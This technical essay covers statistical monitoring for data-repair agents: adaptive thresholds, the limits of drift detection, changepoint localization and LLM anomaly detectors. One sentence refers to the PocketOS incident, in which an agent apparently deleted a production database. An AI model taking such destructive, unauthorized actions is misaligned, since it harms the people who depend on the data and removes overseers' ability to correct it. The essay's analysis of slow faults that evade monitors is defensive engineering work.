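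Keeping the count close to its target also has a drawback when the data are stable. Even with the ideal fixed threshold, the number of alarms in 10,000 checks would vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 30 around 1,000. A rule that holds the count much closer than that has to add or remove alarms. Gui and colleagues propose a method that uses an ordinary calibrated threshold until one more alarm, or one more quiet check, would take the count outside its limits. Then it suppresses or forces an alarm regardless of the new value. They prove that this reduces accuracy only slightly if the limits on the count widen at least in proportion to the square root of the number of checks, and more if the limits are tighter. A forced alarm on a dashboard is a nuisance, but an agent that acts on one overwrites a value only because there have been too few alarms lately.

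### What a moving threshold absorbs

Atarmla (2026), in *The Price of Self-Calibration*, uses the same sum to calculate how many alarms a fault can cause. If a fault permanently raises all scores by δ, measured in standard deviations of the normal noise, the threshold ends up about δ higher than it would have been without the fault. Each extra alarm raises the threshold by η, so the fault causes about δ/η extra alarms in total. With δ = 1 and η = 0.05, that is 20 alarms, whether the fault lasts a month or ten years.

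For normally distributed scores and α = 10%, about half of these 20 alarms should come within 54 checks and 18 of them within roughly 210. With hourly checks, engineers have about nine days to notice the fault before the alarm rate returns to normal, even though the fault is still there.

A slow fault gives even less warning. If scores rise by c per check, the threshold has to rise by c per check to keep up, which requires an alarm rate of α + c/η. Suppose a warehouse scale's readings drift upward, so that scores rise by 0.001 per hourly check. The alarm rate goes from 10% to 12% and is still 12% after 11 months, when the error has reached eight standard deviations. The threshold fails to keep up, and the alarm rate approaches 100%, only when c reaches η(1 − α), which is 0.045 per check here.

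Atarmla simulated these faults with α = 10% and η = 0.05:

| Fault | Predicted | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Jump of 0.5 | 10 extra alarms | 10.00 |
| Jump of 1 | 20 extra alarms | 20.00 |
| Jump of 3 | 60 extra alarms | 60.00 |
| Slope of 0.001 per check | Alarm rate of 12% | 12.00% |
| Slope of 0.008 per check | Alarm rate of 26% | 26.00% |
| Slope of 0.04 per check | Alarm rate of 90% | 90.00% |
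| Slope of 0.05 per check | Alarm rate of 100% | 100.00% |

For the jumps in the table, each of the 50 runs gave exactly the predicted number. This is expected because the laws follow from the update rule. The simulations used independent normal noise and faults that add to the score, so they confirm the algebra but don't show how closely real tables follow it.

Counting the extra alarms can still reveal drift. Each alarm makes the next one a little less likely, so alarms are more evenly spaced than independent events. Over 800 checks, the alarm rate of a sound stream has a standard deviation of 0.40 percentage points, compared with 1.06 if alarms were independent. Atarmla ran two detectors on the alarm rate, each based on one of these standard deviations, and neither raised a false alarm in 40 runs. The detector based on 0.40 caught every drift that added 1.2 points to the alarm rate. The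 detector based on 1.06 caught none of those and only 12% of drifts that added 1.6 points.

An engineer can detect a slow drift from the alarm counts, but the counts rise in the same way if parcels really are getting heavier.

### A limit on every monitor

Suppose the retailer accepts that average parcel weight may drift by up to 1 gram a day in either direction as customers change what they buy. Whatever the drift within that limit, the monitor may raise a false alarm with a probability of at most 5%. Compare two possible years:

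- The scale is accurate, and parcels get heavier by 1 gram a day.
- Parcels get lighter by 1 gram a day, while a fault makes the scale read 2 grams heavier each day.

In both years the recorded weights rise by 1 gram a day with the same noise, so the monitor receives the same data. It has at most a 5% chance of raising an alarm in the first year, and therefore at most a 5% chance in the second. By the end of the second year the scale is wrong by 730 grams.

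Atarmla shows that a monitor that must tolerate every drift of speed up to v can't be relied on to detect a fault of speed up to 2v, however large the fault becomes. The argument doesn't depend on how the monitor works, so it applies to e-processes and to any amount of data. It covers only faults up to 2v because two tolerated drifts can't move apart faster than that. Atarmla doesn't claim that faults just above 2v are detectable.

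Engineers may choose v without realising it. If they regard an alarm rate of up to 12% as normal, a monitor with α = 10% and η = 0.05 tolerates drifts of 0.001 standard deviations per check, and faults of twice that speed can pass. A smaller η narrows the gap but makes the monitor slower to adapt to legitimate changes. With η = 0.01, a product launch that raises scores by one standard deviation causes 100 extra false alarms instead of 20.

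The limit of 2v is a worst case. A fault slower than v is hidden even when nothing else is changing, because it looks like a tolerated drift. A fault between v and 2v is hidden only if a real drift partly cancels it. If parcel weights are steady and the scale gains 1.5 grams a day, the records move faster than the retailer allows, which a monitor can detect. An engineer who knows that steady weights are much more common than falling ones can expect to catch many such faults, but has no guarantee.

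The phrase "however large" also depends on tolerating unlimited drift, but parcels can't get lighter forever. If the retailer allows average weight to move at most 200 grams from its starting value, two tolerated drifts can differ by at most 400 grams, so the argument no longer shows that a 730-gram error can go undetected.

In this argument, the monitor has only one series of numbers, and the fault changes only their level. The two years would be distinguishable if the fault also made the readings noisier, or if the monitor had another source of information about the weights.

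### Reference sets, labels and known causes

Freezing a monitor's reference set can keep it from absorbing faults. If the set grows with the stream, faulty values enter it after a fault begins, and later faulty values then look ordinary. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) describes a monitor that ranks every new value against a fixed reference set and bets on the ranks, with a penalty for the uncertainty in that set. It divides one unit of capital among bets that start at different times. With 1,000 reference values and a shift of one standard deviation after 4,000 normal checks, the monitor detected 90% of the shifts within 72 checks, compared with 245 for an earlier method that also used a frozen reference set.

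The number of reference values limits what such a monitor can ever detect. However long it runs, it learns no more about what the data looked like before. Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, calculate the limit for normally distributed data. If a method keeps its lifetime false alarm probability at α for every possible distribution of normal data, its chance of ever detecting a shift of δ standard deviations is at most

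Φ(√n × δ − z).

n is the number of reference values, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α. For a shift of 0.1 standard deviations and α = 5%, the limit is 26% with 100 reference values and 94% with 1,000. With α = 0.1%, a stricter level that an agent might need before deleting data, the limit is only 53% even with 1,000 values.

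A detector with a frozen reference set also treats every lasting change as an anomaly. After the garden furniture launch, someone has to decide that the new prices are legitimate and choose a new reference set. If the agent makes that decision by itself, it can accept faulty data as normal in one step instead of gradually.

Freezing the baseline doesn't guarantee that an alarm comes in time either. In *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, Hong (2026) gradually distorted the sensor readings of simulated walking robots and looked for unusual errors in a model that predicted the next reading. Detection went from almost never to almost always over a narrow range of drift speeds. A one-legged robot often fell before any detector raised an alarm, after an average of 25 steps at one drift speed. Atarmla attributes the narrow range to the laws of adaptive thresholds, but this seems doubtful because Hong's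 detectors compared errors with a fixed baseline from before the drift. Each test also ended within 700 steps of the start of the drift, so the slowest drifts may not have grown large enough to detect.

Labels from outside the stream remove the ambiguity more directly. If the retailer reweighs 20 parcels a week on a certified scale, it can compare two readings of the same parcel, and a shift toward lighter goods won't affect the difference between them. If that difference normally has a standard deviation of 10 grams, the average over 20 parcels has a standard deviation of 2.2 grams, while a fault that grows by 2 grams a day produces a difference of 14 grams after a week. The reweighing takes staff time each week, and a fault can't be detected this way until the next weighing.

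For a deployed model, the outside labels are the true outcomes, which may arrive months after the predictions. They help distinguish changes that make the model worse from changes that don't. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) shows that tests of whether the data still follow the same distribution generally can't make this distinction. In one of its simulations, a shift lowered classification accuracy by more than 10%, but only a small fraction of these tests detected it.

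The retailer can also reduce v by accounting for legitimate drift. It can add up the catalogue weights of the products in each parcel and monitor the difference between that total and the scale reading. A change in what customers buy moves both figures together. If the unexplained drift the retailer has to tolerate falls from 1 gram a day to 0.1, the fastest fault that can go undetected falls from 2 grams a day to 0.2. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) similarly uses physical constraints to look for false data in pedestrian counts.

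This only works if the catalogue is accurate and independent of the scale. A wrong catalogue weight for a popular new product causes false alarms. If staff get the catalogue weights by weighing products on the faulty scale, the fault affects both figures, so the difference stays near zero.

### When the agent changes its own baseline

An agent that repairs data can also shift the baseline, even when the business hasn't changed. Suppose a monthly table contains only correct values from an unchanging normal distribution. The agent replaces every value more than two standard deviations from the mean with the mean. At the end of each month, it calculates a new standard deviation from the repaired table.

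In the first month, the agent overwrites 4.6% of the values. The repaired values are less spread out than the originals, so the limits tighten and the agent overwrites 8.6% in the second month. The share reaches 22% by the sixth month and half by the eleventh, although none of the original values were wrong. With limits at three standard deviations, the share levels off almost at once, rising only from 0.27% to 0.32%. Wider limits therefore prevent the escalation in this simple case, but they don't help when an agent inserts wrong values. Like faulty values in a growing reference set, these become part of the reference data and make similar errors look normal later.

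Overwriting also removes the evidence of false alarms, so an engineer who reviews the repaired table will find few anomalies and may conclude that the agent is working well.

To keep some data that the agent hasn't altered, engineers randomly hold out perhaps 5% of batches before any checks run. The agent may raise alarms in these batches but not change the data, and a person reviews every alarm. If 3 of 30 alarms in a quarter are false, the estimated false share is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 27%. The choice has to be random, because holding out easy batches would make the agent look more accurate than it is.

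The engineers can also learn the normal range from the holdout alone, so that the agent's repairs no longer affect the range. Real faults in the held-out batches then remain until a person corrects them. A regularly renewed holdout also does not solve the problem of slow faults, because a drifting scale affects held-out parcels as much as the others. The engineers still need a frozen reference set or outside labels for those faults.

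A log of original values covers the other 95%. For each write, it records the old value, the new value, the time, the score and threshold behind the alarm, and the detector version. Engineers can use this log to undo a repair, recalculate the normal range without the agent's changes, and compare old values with invoices or other outside records. The log doesn't prove that an old value was correct, and it can't reverse an order someone has already placed because of the new value.

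The log has to be stored where the agent can add entries but can't change or delete existing ones. If PocketOS had kept such a log on the same storage volume as its production database, the agent would have deleted both. A complete log takes up storage and may retain personal data that the company has promised to erase. A company that can't keep the original values long enough to check them should probably let the agent flag those fields but not overwrite them.

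## Deciding what changed and which records are wrong

Even a true alarm can lead to a wrong repair. Suppose the retailer's average order value jumps from €40 to €60, too large a rise to be chance. Customers may be buying more, or a faulty job may have inflated the values, perhaps by adding the shipping fee twice. Or only the mix of orders may have shifted. If 80% of orders averaged €20 and 20% averaged €120, the overall average was €40. When the share of large orders doubles to 40%, the average becomes €60, although neither kind of order has changed. An agent that scaled every order down to restore the old average would do harm in all three cases, because even the shipping error needs a different correction for each order.

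### Low ozone, a cooling ocean and rising pay

NASA's software flagged doubtful satellite ozone readings but kept them, according to Bhartia and McPeters, two NASA scientists who worked on the data (*The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, 2018). Their account contradicts a popular story that NASA missed the Antarctic ozone hole because the software threw away the low readings. In a letter printed in Pukelsheim's *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (1990), McPeters gives the threshold as 180 Dobson units, the usual measure of total ozone. Nobody had reliably measured less before 1983. In mid-1984, when the team processed the data for October 1983, the number of flags jumped.

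The team first suspected the satellite, which was well past its design life, but soon ruled out a fault. As RealClimate (2017) points out, readings from the rest of the world looked normal, and a failing sensor would probably have distorted those too. The team then compared the readings with those from a trusted ground station at the South Pole, which had reported a normal 300 units. The station's figure was wrong because its operators had measured at the wrong wavelengths. The satellite team held back its result until the station's data for October 1984 confirmed the low values. British scientists published first, in May 1985.

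An agent with permission to overwrite flagged values would have had a true alarm and a trusted, independent reference, but copying in the reference values would have erased the ozone hole from the data. The processing software did need repair. It relied on standard ozone profiles that covered only 200 to 650 units, so it couldn't handle lower amounts reliably, and the team extended the profiles downwards.

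In 2006, oceanographers mistook instrument errors for a real change when they reported that the upper ocean had cooled rapidly. Willis, Lyman and colleagues (2007), in *Correction to "Recent cooling of the upper ocean"*, traced the cooling to two instrument biases, both much larger than the sampling error in the original paper. Willis (2008) describes a large cold bias in a small fraction of the Argo floats, which drift through the ocean measuring temperature, and a smaller but more widespread warm bias in probes dropped from ships. More readings from the same instruments would only have narrowed the error bars around a wrong value. According to NASA Earth Observatory's *Two Kinds of Bad Data*, Willis found the bad floats by comparing ocean temperatures with sea level data.

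A shift in the mix of records can also change an average sharply. In April 2020, average hourly pay in the American private sector rose by $1.34 to $30.01, after a rise of 15 cents in March, while employers cut 20.5 million jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2020) attributes the rise largely to job losses among lower-paid workers. An alarm would have been justified, but the rise alone gave an agent no reason to correct anyone's wage. Comparing pay within groups of similar jobs is a better check, because a change only in the mix of groups leaves each group's average unchanged.

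### Changed inputs and changed relations

For a deployed model, statisticians separate two kinds of change. Let X be the model's inputs and Y the outcome it predicts. The retailer might use an order's price and product type (X) to predict whether the customer will return it (Y). The joint distribution splits into two parts:

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X).

In an input change, also called covariate shift or virtual drift, P(X) changes and P(Y | X) stays the same. For example, customers order more furniture but are as likely as before to return a sofa at a given price. In a relation change, also called concept shift or real drift, P(Y | X) changes. For example, if the retailer makes returns free, customers become more likely to return the same sofa.

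A monitor that counts the model's errors can't separate an input change from a relation change. Suppose the model is wrong on 5% of clothing orders and 20% of furniture orders. If furniture grows from 10% to 50% of orders, the overall error rate rises from 6.5% to 12.5% even though the relation hasn't changed. An agent that retrains whenever errors rise treats every alarm as a relation change. A monitor that looks only at inputs can report only input changes. If returns become free but people keep ordering the same things, it raises no alarm.

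Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, matches each diagnosis to a repair:

| Diagnosis | Repair |
|---|---|
| The relation changed | Retrain the model |
| Only the inputs changed | Reweight the training data or recalibrate the model |
| Old and new inputs barely overlap | Collect more data or choose a new reference period |

Reweighting gives more influence to past records that resemble the new mix of inputs. A model that still predicts well for each kind of input may not need repair.

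### A monitor with two measurements

Oda's two-axis monitor measures both kinds of change. It mixes equal numbers of records from a reference period and a recent period, then trains two classifiers to predict which period each record came from. The first uses only the inputs, and the second also uses the outcome. If the relation between inputs and outcome hasn't changed, the outcome adds no information about the period once the inputs are known, so the second classifier does no better than the first, however much the inputs have changed.

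Let L₁ and L₂ be the average log losses of the two classifiers on records they didn't train on. Pure guessing gives a loss of log 2, or 0.693. The monitor calculates

input change = log 2 − L₁ and relation change = L₁ − L₂.

With ideal classifiers, the input measure and the relation measure can't add up to more than log 2, so the relation measure must be small when the inputs alone almost identify the period. If the input measure reaches 90% of its maximum, the relation measure can't exceed 0.07, even if every outcome now follows a new rule. The monitor then reports that the periods are incomparable, because a small relation measure would not be evidence that the old model still works.

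A weak first classifier can make the relation appear to have changed when it has not. In *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators*, Oda (2026) constructed a case where the true relation measure was zero but simple linear classifiers gave 0.024. More flexible classifiers gave −0.003.

Oda tested the monitor on four families of simulated streams, using ten random seeds for each family. Two families, SEA and STAGGER, had a relation change, a third had only an input change, and the fourth had no change. Each stream had 20,000 records, and any change came halfway through. ADWIN, DDM, EDDM and Page–Hinkley are standard monitors of a model's errors, while D3 trains a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones.

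| Detector | Runs with a false alarm | Changes missed | Delay in records |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | 18% | 60% on SEA | 56–5,320 |
| DDM | 65% | 5% | 21–660 |
| EDDM | 100% | No figure | No figure |
| Page–Hinkley | 13% | 5% | 90–690 |
| D3 | 0% | All relation changes | 1,000 |
| WATCH, re-implemented | 20% | 60% on SEA | 34–5,506 |
| Two-axis monitor | 0% | 0% | 500–1,650 |

The two-axis monitor also identified the type of every change correctly. Oda then tried to tune the other detectors to raise no false alarms on unchanged streams. None of the tested settings achieved this for DDM or EDDM, and those that did for Page–Hinkley also made it miss every SEA change.

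The sample is small, so the true probability of a false alarm per run could still be about 9% despite none in 40 runs, and the miss rate could be about 12% despite no misses in 30 runs. The simulated changes were also unusually clean. In INSECTS, a real dataset of insect recordings at different temperatures, all five documented changes affected both the inputs and the relation, which the monitor reports as a relation change.

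The relation measure also can't be computed until outcomes arrive. When Oda delayed the outcomes by 1,000 records, the monitor detected relation changes exactly 1,000 records later. A retailer with a 30-day return period would have to wait about a month to use this diagnosis on recent orders.

### WATCH

The closest alternative is *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025). It scores each record by how badly the model predicted it, ranks that score among earlier ones, and tests whether the ranks are random by betting that they aren't. After a mild input change, it gives more weight to earlier records that resemble the new ones, so that the change alone doesn't win the bet. A second monitor bets only on the inputs.

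Prinster and colleagues illustrate the diagnosis with a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If more young adults arrive and the model already handles them well, only the input monitor should react, and the hospital can keep the model. If patients are much older than any in the training data, both monitors should react. If a new microbe is especially dangerous to children, only the main monitor should react, which points to a relation change.

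This last diagnosis depends partly on the input monitor not having raised an alarm, but that monitor may not have collected enough evidence yet. The main monitor can also raise an alarm because WATCH has estimated the weights badly. The main monitor's false alarm guarantee covers only streams in which the relation is unchanged and the weights are correct.

On three real datasets with artificial relation changes, WATCH took an average of 116 to 190 records to raise an alarm. An earlier method that tracks the model's errors directly took 537 to 803 with the same 1% limit on false alarms. In Oda's comparison, WATCH also detected sharp changes much faster than the two-axis monitor, taking 34 to 51 records on STAGGER. But it missed three of five SEA changes and raised false alarms on two of five unchanged streams. Oda's results are weak evidence about the original system because these counts are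 tiny and Oda ran a re-implementation of WATCH under a protocol designed for the two-axis monitor.

### Whether the diagnosis improves the repair

Oda also used the diagnosis to choose the repair. One policy retrained the model after every alarm, using 2,000 labelled records each time. The typed policy retrained only after a relation change. On SEA, both policies reached an accuracy of 0.917, compared with 0.867 for a model that never changed. On STAGGER, both reached 0.862, compared with 0.604. On the stream where only the inputs changed, always retraining used 2,000 labels to raise accuracy from 0.894 to 0.896. The typed policy kept the old model and used no labels.

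The experiment shows a saving in labels, but not that unnecessary retraining damages a model, since accuracy rose slightly. The typed policy is still attractive for an agent because fewer writes mean fewer chances for error, but the benefit depends on how expensive labels are and how risky it is to replace the model.

The monitor also needs a way to defer when a change is unclear. When the relation measure was close to its threshold, a version that recalculated an ordinary confidence interval after every block reached a decision in 63% of runs, and those decisions split almost evenly between the two possible actions. A version based on e-processes deferred instead. Oda reports the e-process version's extra delay as 20% in one comparison and 1.8 to 2.6 times in another.

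None of these diagnoses shows whether the records are correct. In another experiment, Oda simulated a change in labelling guidelines by swapping the labels of two similar forest classes in a region with 22% of the records. The inputs were identical, so no input monitor could detect the change, but the relation measure was nine standard errors above its normal level. An agent following the repair table would retrain on the new labels, which is right if the new guideline is better but wrong if the annotators misread it. An update to an LLM that supplies labels can have the same effect.

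### Where the bad records begin

Once the agent knows that a fault has corrupted the data, it has to decide which records to correct. It knows the alarm came at record τ, but not the earlier record T at which the fault began. *Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization* (Saha and Ramdas, 2025) simulates a rise of one standard deviation at record 100. A CUSUM raised the alarm about 14 records later on average. An agent that corrected only the records since the alarm would leave those 14 wrong. If it went back 50 records to be safe, it would damage about 36 good ones. The best single estimate of T was off by about three records on average.

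Saha and Ramdas therefore calculate a confidence set, a list of all the change-points that the data can't rule out. When the distributions before and after the change are known, it works as follows:

1. Find the change-point that fits the data best.
2. Compare every other candidate t with it. The two disagree only about the records between them, so multiply the likelihood ratios of those records in favour of the best fit. Call the product Mₜ.
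3. Keep t in the set if Mₜ is below 2/(αrₜ).

Here α is the permitted error, and rₜ is the probability that the detector reaches record t without a false alarm. The agent can estimate rₜ by running the detector on simulated normal data. The 2 appears because the best fit can lie on either side of t, so Ville's inequality has to cover both directions.

With α = 5% and rₜ close to 1, the threshold is 40, which has a natural logarithm of 3.7. For a shift of one standard deviation, each record adds about 0.5 to log Mₜ. Candidates more than about seven records from the best fit therefore tend to drop out, which leaves about 15. In the simulation, the sets contained 15.6 records on average, and tuning the thresholds by simulation reduced this to 12.3.

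An ordinary confidence interval assumes the number of records was fixed in advance. Here the detector stopped because the latest records looked unusual, so they aren't a typical sample of what follows the change. An older method by Wu, designed for the CUSUM, relies on approximations that become exact only for long runs. Wu's confidence sets were about as large as those of Saha and Ramdas, but after a true alarm Wu's sets contained the real change-point only 82% to 86% of the time, against a target of 95%.

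The guarantee applies only to true alarms, which is why the formula includes rₜ. To be wrong in at most 5% of the runs that reach record t without a false alarm, the test of t may be wrong in at most 5% × rₜ of all runs. If half of all runs end in a false alarm before t, the threshold doubles, which adds one or two records on each side.

The method produces a set even after a false alarm, because the best-fitting record always stays in it. In one simulation with a change at record 500, the set contained the change-point after 96% of true alarms but in only 57% of all runs. In most of the runs where the set missed the change-point, the alarm had come before anything changed, so an agent that trusted the set would have corrected sound data.

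Saha and Ramdas prove that no set limited to the records before the alarm can avoid this problem if the detector has a finite ARL. Limiting the PFA solves it. If the PFA is at most ζ, the set contains the true change-point with probability at least (1 − α)(1 − ζ), which is about 94% for α = 5% and ζ = 1%.

In *Distribution-free changepoint localization after sequential change detection*, Saha and Ramdas (2026) drop the requirement to know the distributions and assume only that the order of records carries no information within the period before the change or within the period after it. For each candidate t, the method ranks every later record among the records since t. If the change came at t, these ranks are random. If it came later, the records since t include some from before the change and some from after it, and a bet that the ranks are not random can grow. This rules out candidates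 that are too early, and running the same bet backwards from t rules out those that are too late.

The agent can leave alone all records before the earliest candidate remaining in the set and correct those from the latest candidate onwards. The records in between can be checked by a person or against a second data source. If each end of the set is wrong after at most 2.5% of true alarms, both ends are right after at least 95% of them.

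This division works only if the fault affects every record after the change-point. In the ocean data, most floats worked properly throughout, so a correction by date alone would have damaged good readings. An agent has to separate the data by float, warehouse or supplier before it looks for a change-point in each group.

### Cause, affected records and replacement values

To correct data after a true alarm, an agent needs to know the cause, which records the fault affected and what their correct values are. Each of these can be missing when the others are known:

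| Case | Cause | Affected records | Correct values | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse weights in grams | Known | Known | Divide by 1,000 | The agent can overwrite |
| South Pole ozone, late 1983 | Wrong wavelengths | October to December | Unrecoverable | Scientists retracted the data |
| US unemployment, April 2020 | Misclassified workers | Only their number, roughly | Unemployed | The bureau left the records unchanged |

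In the last case, interviewers had recorded many workers as employed but absent when their workplaces had closed because of the pandemic. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that counting them correctly would have raised the unemployment rate by almost five percentage points. It based this on how many more workers were recorded as absent than in a typical April, a method that estimates the size of the error but doesn't identify the misclassified workers. The bureau accepts survey answers as recorded, so it published the estimate beside the official rate of 14.7%. An agent can similarly attach a warning to a table instead of guessing which rows to change.

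The cause of a fault is often the hardest thing to find. In *TRACE*, Zuniga, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) inserted faults into simulated household tasks and trained models to diagnose them. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the models scored about 0.70 at naming the affected part of the system but only 0.49 at naming the mechanism. Part of the gap is because the models had to choose among ten mechanisms but only five parts.

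Replacement values can also be uncertain when the agent estimates them from the data. Suppose a scale starts to read too high by an unknown amount, and the alarm comes after 14 faulty readings. Even if the agent knows the change-point and the normal mean exactly, it can estimate the error from those readings only to within about half a standard deviation. If the true error is one standard deviation, the agent could subtract anywhere from half to one and a half times the correct amount. Weighing a certified test weight on the scale would measure the error directly.

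## Turning an LLM's anomaly score into a false alarm rate

An engineer can look up a CUSUM's average run length for a given threshold in a table, but no such table exists for an LLM detector. If the retailer's agent shows a batch of orders to an LLM and gets back "90% likely to be faulty", nobody can calculate how often the LLM would return 90% or more for a sound batch. The engineers have to measure that rate on data they know to be sound, and the method depends on what the LLM contributes to the detector.

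### Four ways to use an LLM as a detector

The simplest way to get an anomaly score from an LLM is to put the data into the prompt and ask for a label, a probability or the positions of the anomalous values. Alternatively, the agent can ask for a forecast of the next values and use the forecast error as the score.

Asking the model the same question several times gives another kind of score, the fraction of answers that call the batch faulty. But answers from the same model tend to contain the same mistakes. If the model calls an unusual but correct batch faulty every time, asking again won't prevent the false alarm.

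The agent can also ignore the LLM's answers and pass the LLM's internal representation of the data to a conventional detector. Hermary, Mejri and Aouada (2026) did this in *Evaluating Language Model Features for Zero-Shot Time-Series Anomaly Detection Under Isolation Assumption*, using fairly small, older models such as GPT-2 and Mistral-7B on four sets of monitoring data, mostly industrial. Their detector was an Isolation Forest, which splits the data at random and flags points that are isolated after few splits. It worked better on the LLMs' features than on the raw data, but models with random weights, which had learned nothing from text, often did as well as the trained ones or better. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from the structure of the network rather than from its training.

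Finally, an LLM can write a detector as ordinary code. In *LLM as Detector* (2026), for instance, the prompt summarises normal records from a table, and the LLM returns a program that scores new ones. The program scores records without the LLM and gives the same record the same score every time.

### Accuracy and false positives on time series

Most of the 2026 evaluations report an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are true) with recall (the share of anomalies detected) on a scale from 0 to 100. F1 doesn't count the normal cases that correctly raise no alarm, so readers can't calculate the false positive rate from it.

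*Evaluating Large Language Models for Time Series Anomaly Detection in Aerospace Software* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 on simulated satellite readings. When the models forecast a single sensor's readings, both reached an F1 of 71, compared with 32 for GCAD, a neural network trained on normal data. With several sensors at once, they scored between 42 and 57, while GCAD scored above 90. They correctly judged whether a stretch of multi-sensor data contained an anomaly 41% to 57% of the time, about as often as guessing. Their accuracy was low mainly because they raised false alarms, mistaking normal fluctuations in other sensors for faults.

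The same paper replays a real satellite failure from July 2022. Qwen3 detected the fault promptly but also raised false alarms during 56 of the preceding 1,000 seconds. Adding one example of normal data to the prompt removed these false alarms. Adding the most similar stretch of past data instead increased them to 259 seconds. This shows how much the false alarm rate can depend on the prompt, though one incident can't establish the rate itself.

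LLMs detect anomalies better when they can use numerical tools. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Time Series Anomalies Like an Expert*, gave agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 access to tools such as z-scores and CUSUM. Across three collections of web and server data, the agents averaged an F1 of 66.3, compared with 46.1 for the best neural network and 53.2 for a simple method that removes trend and seasonality and examines the remainder. Without the tools, the agents' F1 on the Yahoo data fell from 79.7 to 34.8. The system gives each finding a confidence score from 0 to 100 and drops those below 50. Kang, Kim and colleagues say this score is not a calibrated probability, so the cut-off of 50 doesn't correspond to any known false positive rate.

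F1 can also improve while false alarms increase. In *Structured Frequency-Domain Evidence for LLM-Based Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, Seo, Son and colleagues (2026) added a summary of each series' periodic patterns to the prompt. With the model Qwen2.5-VL-72B, F1 rose from 67.1 to 73.7, but the share of fully normal series with at least one false alarm rose from 0.20% to 2.17%. These percentages are consistent with 1 and 11 series out of about 508, so the true value of the higher rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 4%. Seo and colleagues also tested a detector that never raises an alarm, which got an F1 of 31.8, mostly because the data include so many normal series. GPT-4o with an older text-only prompt got 17.8.

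*LLM-Assisted Logic Rule Learning* (Zhang and Jain, 2026) compared direct LLM detection with LLM-written rules at Amazon. The data were weekly stock figures for 10,000 products, 892 of them anomalous. The Isolation Forest in the table is a version that Amazon already used for whole product categories. The false positive rates in the table follow from precision and recall.

| Detector | Recall | Precision | False positive rate | Running time |
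|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.0% | 97.0% | 0.3% | 5 hours |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 93.1% | 95.0% | 0.5% | 88 minutes |
| LLM-written rules | 91.0% | 93.0% | 0.7% | 4 seconds |
| Isolation Forest | 84.0% | 80.0% | 2.1% | 21 minutes |
| Anomaly Transformer | 90.0% | 72.0% | 3.4% | 7 minutes |

The LLMs had an advantage over the conventional detectors because they could use the business context. For example, a sharp fall in an out-of-stock figure is good news, but a detector that checks only for broken patterns flags it.

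But the comparison probably makes the LLMs look better than they are. They produced the labels themselves, with experts reviewing samples, and Zhang and Jain accepted a label only when all the models agreed, which may have kept the hardest cases out of the test. Even a rate of 0.7% is high for a system that checks hundreds of millions of products a week, since every 100 million normal products would set off about 670,000 false alarms. Anomalies were also common in this test. If only one check in 1,000 found a real fault, as in the retailer's tables, about 12% of the rules' alarms would be true.

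False positive rates differ between models even on the same task. *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026) tested how well 15 LLMs could tell whether texts were machine-written, using a set that included 1,000 texts by people. Most of the newest models had low error rates, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.1 did worse than the rest of their generation, and the older GPT-4o had a comparatively high false positive rate. A rate measured for one model may therefore not hold for its replacement.

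### Two meanings of "calibrated"

People call a detector calibrated in two senses. Probability calibration means that, for example, 80% of the cases with a score of 80% are faults. False positive control means the detector flags at most a chosen share α of normal cases.

Suppose the retailer's LLM gives each batch an anomaly score of either 80% or some much lower figure, and the agent flags every batch that scores 80%. The table shows 10,000 batches in each of three situations.

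| Situation | Faulty batches | Batches that get 80% | Faulty among those | Sound batches flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established tables | 500 | 500 | 400 (80%) | 100 of 9,500 (1.1%) |
| Tables during a migration | 5,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 (80%) | 1,000 of 5,000 (20%) |
| Established tables after a clean-up | 10 | 113 | 8 (7%) | 105 of 9,990 (1.1%) |

In both the established tables and the migration, a score of 80% correctly indicates an 80% chance of a fault. Yet the false positive rate is 1.1% in the established tables and 20% during the migration, so calibrating the probabilities doesn't control false positives. After the clean-up, the LLM scores sound and faulty batches as it did before, so the false positive rate stays at 1.1%. But faults are now so rare that a batch with a score of 80% has only a 7% chance of being faulty.

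More generally, let r be the share of all batches that the agent flags, c the share of flagged batches that are faulty, and π the share of all batches that are faulty. The false positive rate is then

r(1 − c)/(1 − π).

Probability calibration fixes only c, and a perfectly calibrated detector can still be useless. If 5% of batches are faulty, an LLM that returns 5% for every batch is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell faulty batches from good ones.

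An engineer who knows how common faults were before and after the clean-up can correct the probability. In the established tables, a faulty batch is 76 times as likely as a sound one to get a score of 80%. Multiplying the new odds of a fault, 10 to 9,990, by 76 gives odds of 760 to 9,990, or a probability of about 7%. This works only if the remaining faults are as easy to recognise as the old ones.

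### Overconfident answers

The probabilities that LLMs state are often not calibrated. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, asked small models such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku to estimate quantities like the number of pennies needed to cover Pennsylvania, and to give a range around each estimate. Ranges that should have contained the true answer 99% of the time did so only about 65% of the time. Asking for more certainty barely helped. GPT-4o mini's ranges contained the answer 63% of the time when the target was 90%, and 64% when it was 99%. If an anomaly detector behaves like this, it is hard to tell apart its highest scores, which is where the threshold for a write would lie.

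Results for larger and newer models are more mixed. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 frontier models on 200 multiple-choice questions. Two scored better than the human tester on a measure of stated confidence, while several did worse than a baseline that guesses at random and states its confidence accordingly. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones. *Position* (2026) cites evidence that reinforcement learning, a common stage of LLM training, can make calibration worse.

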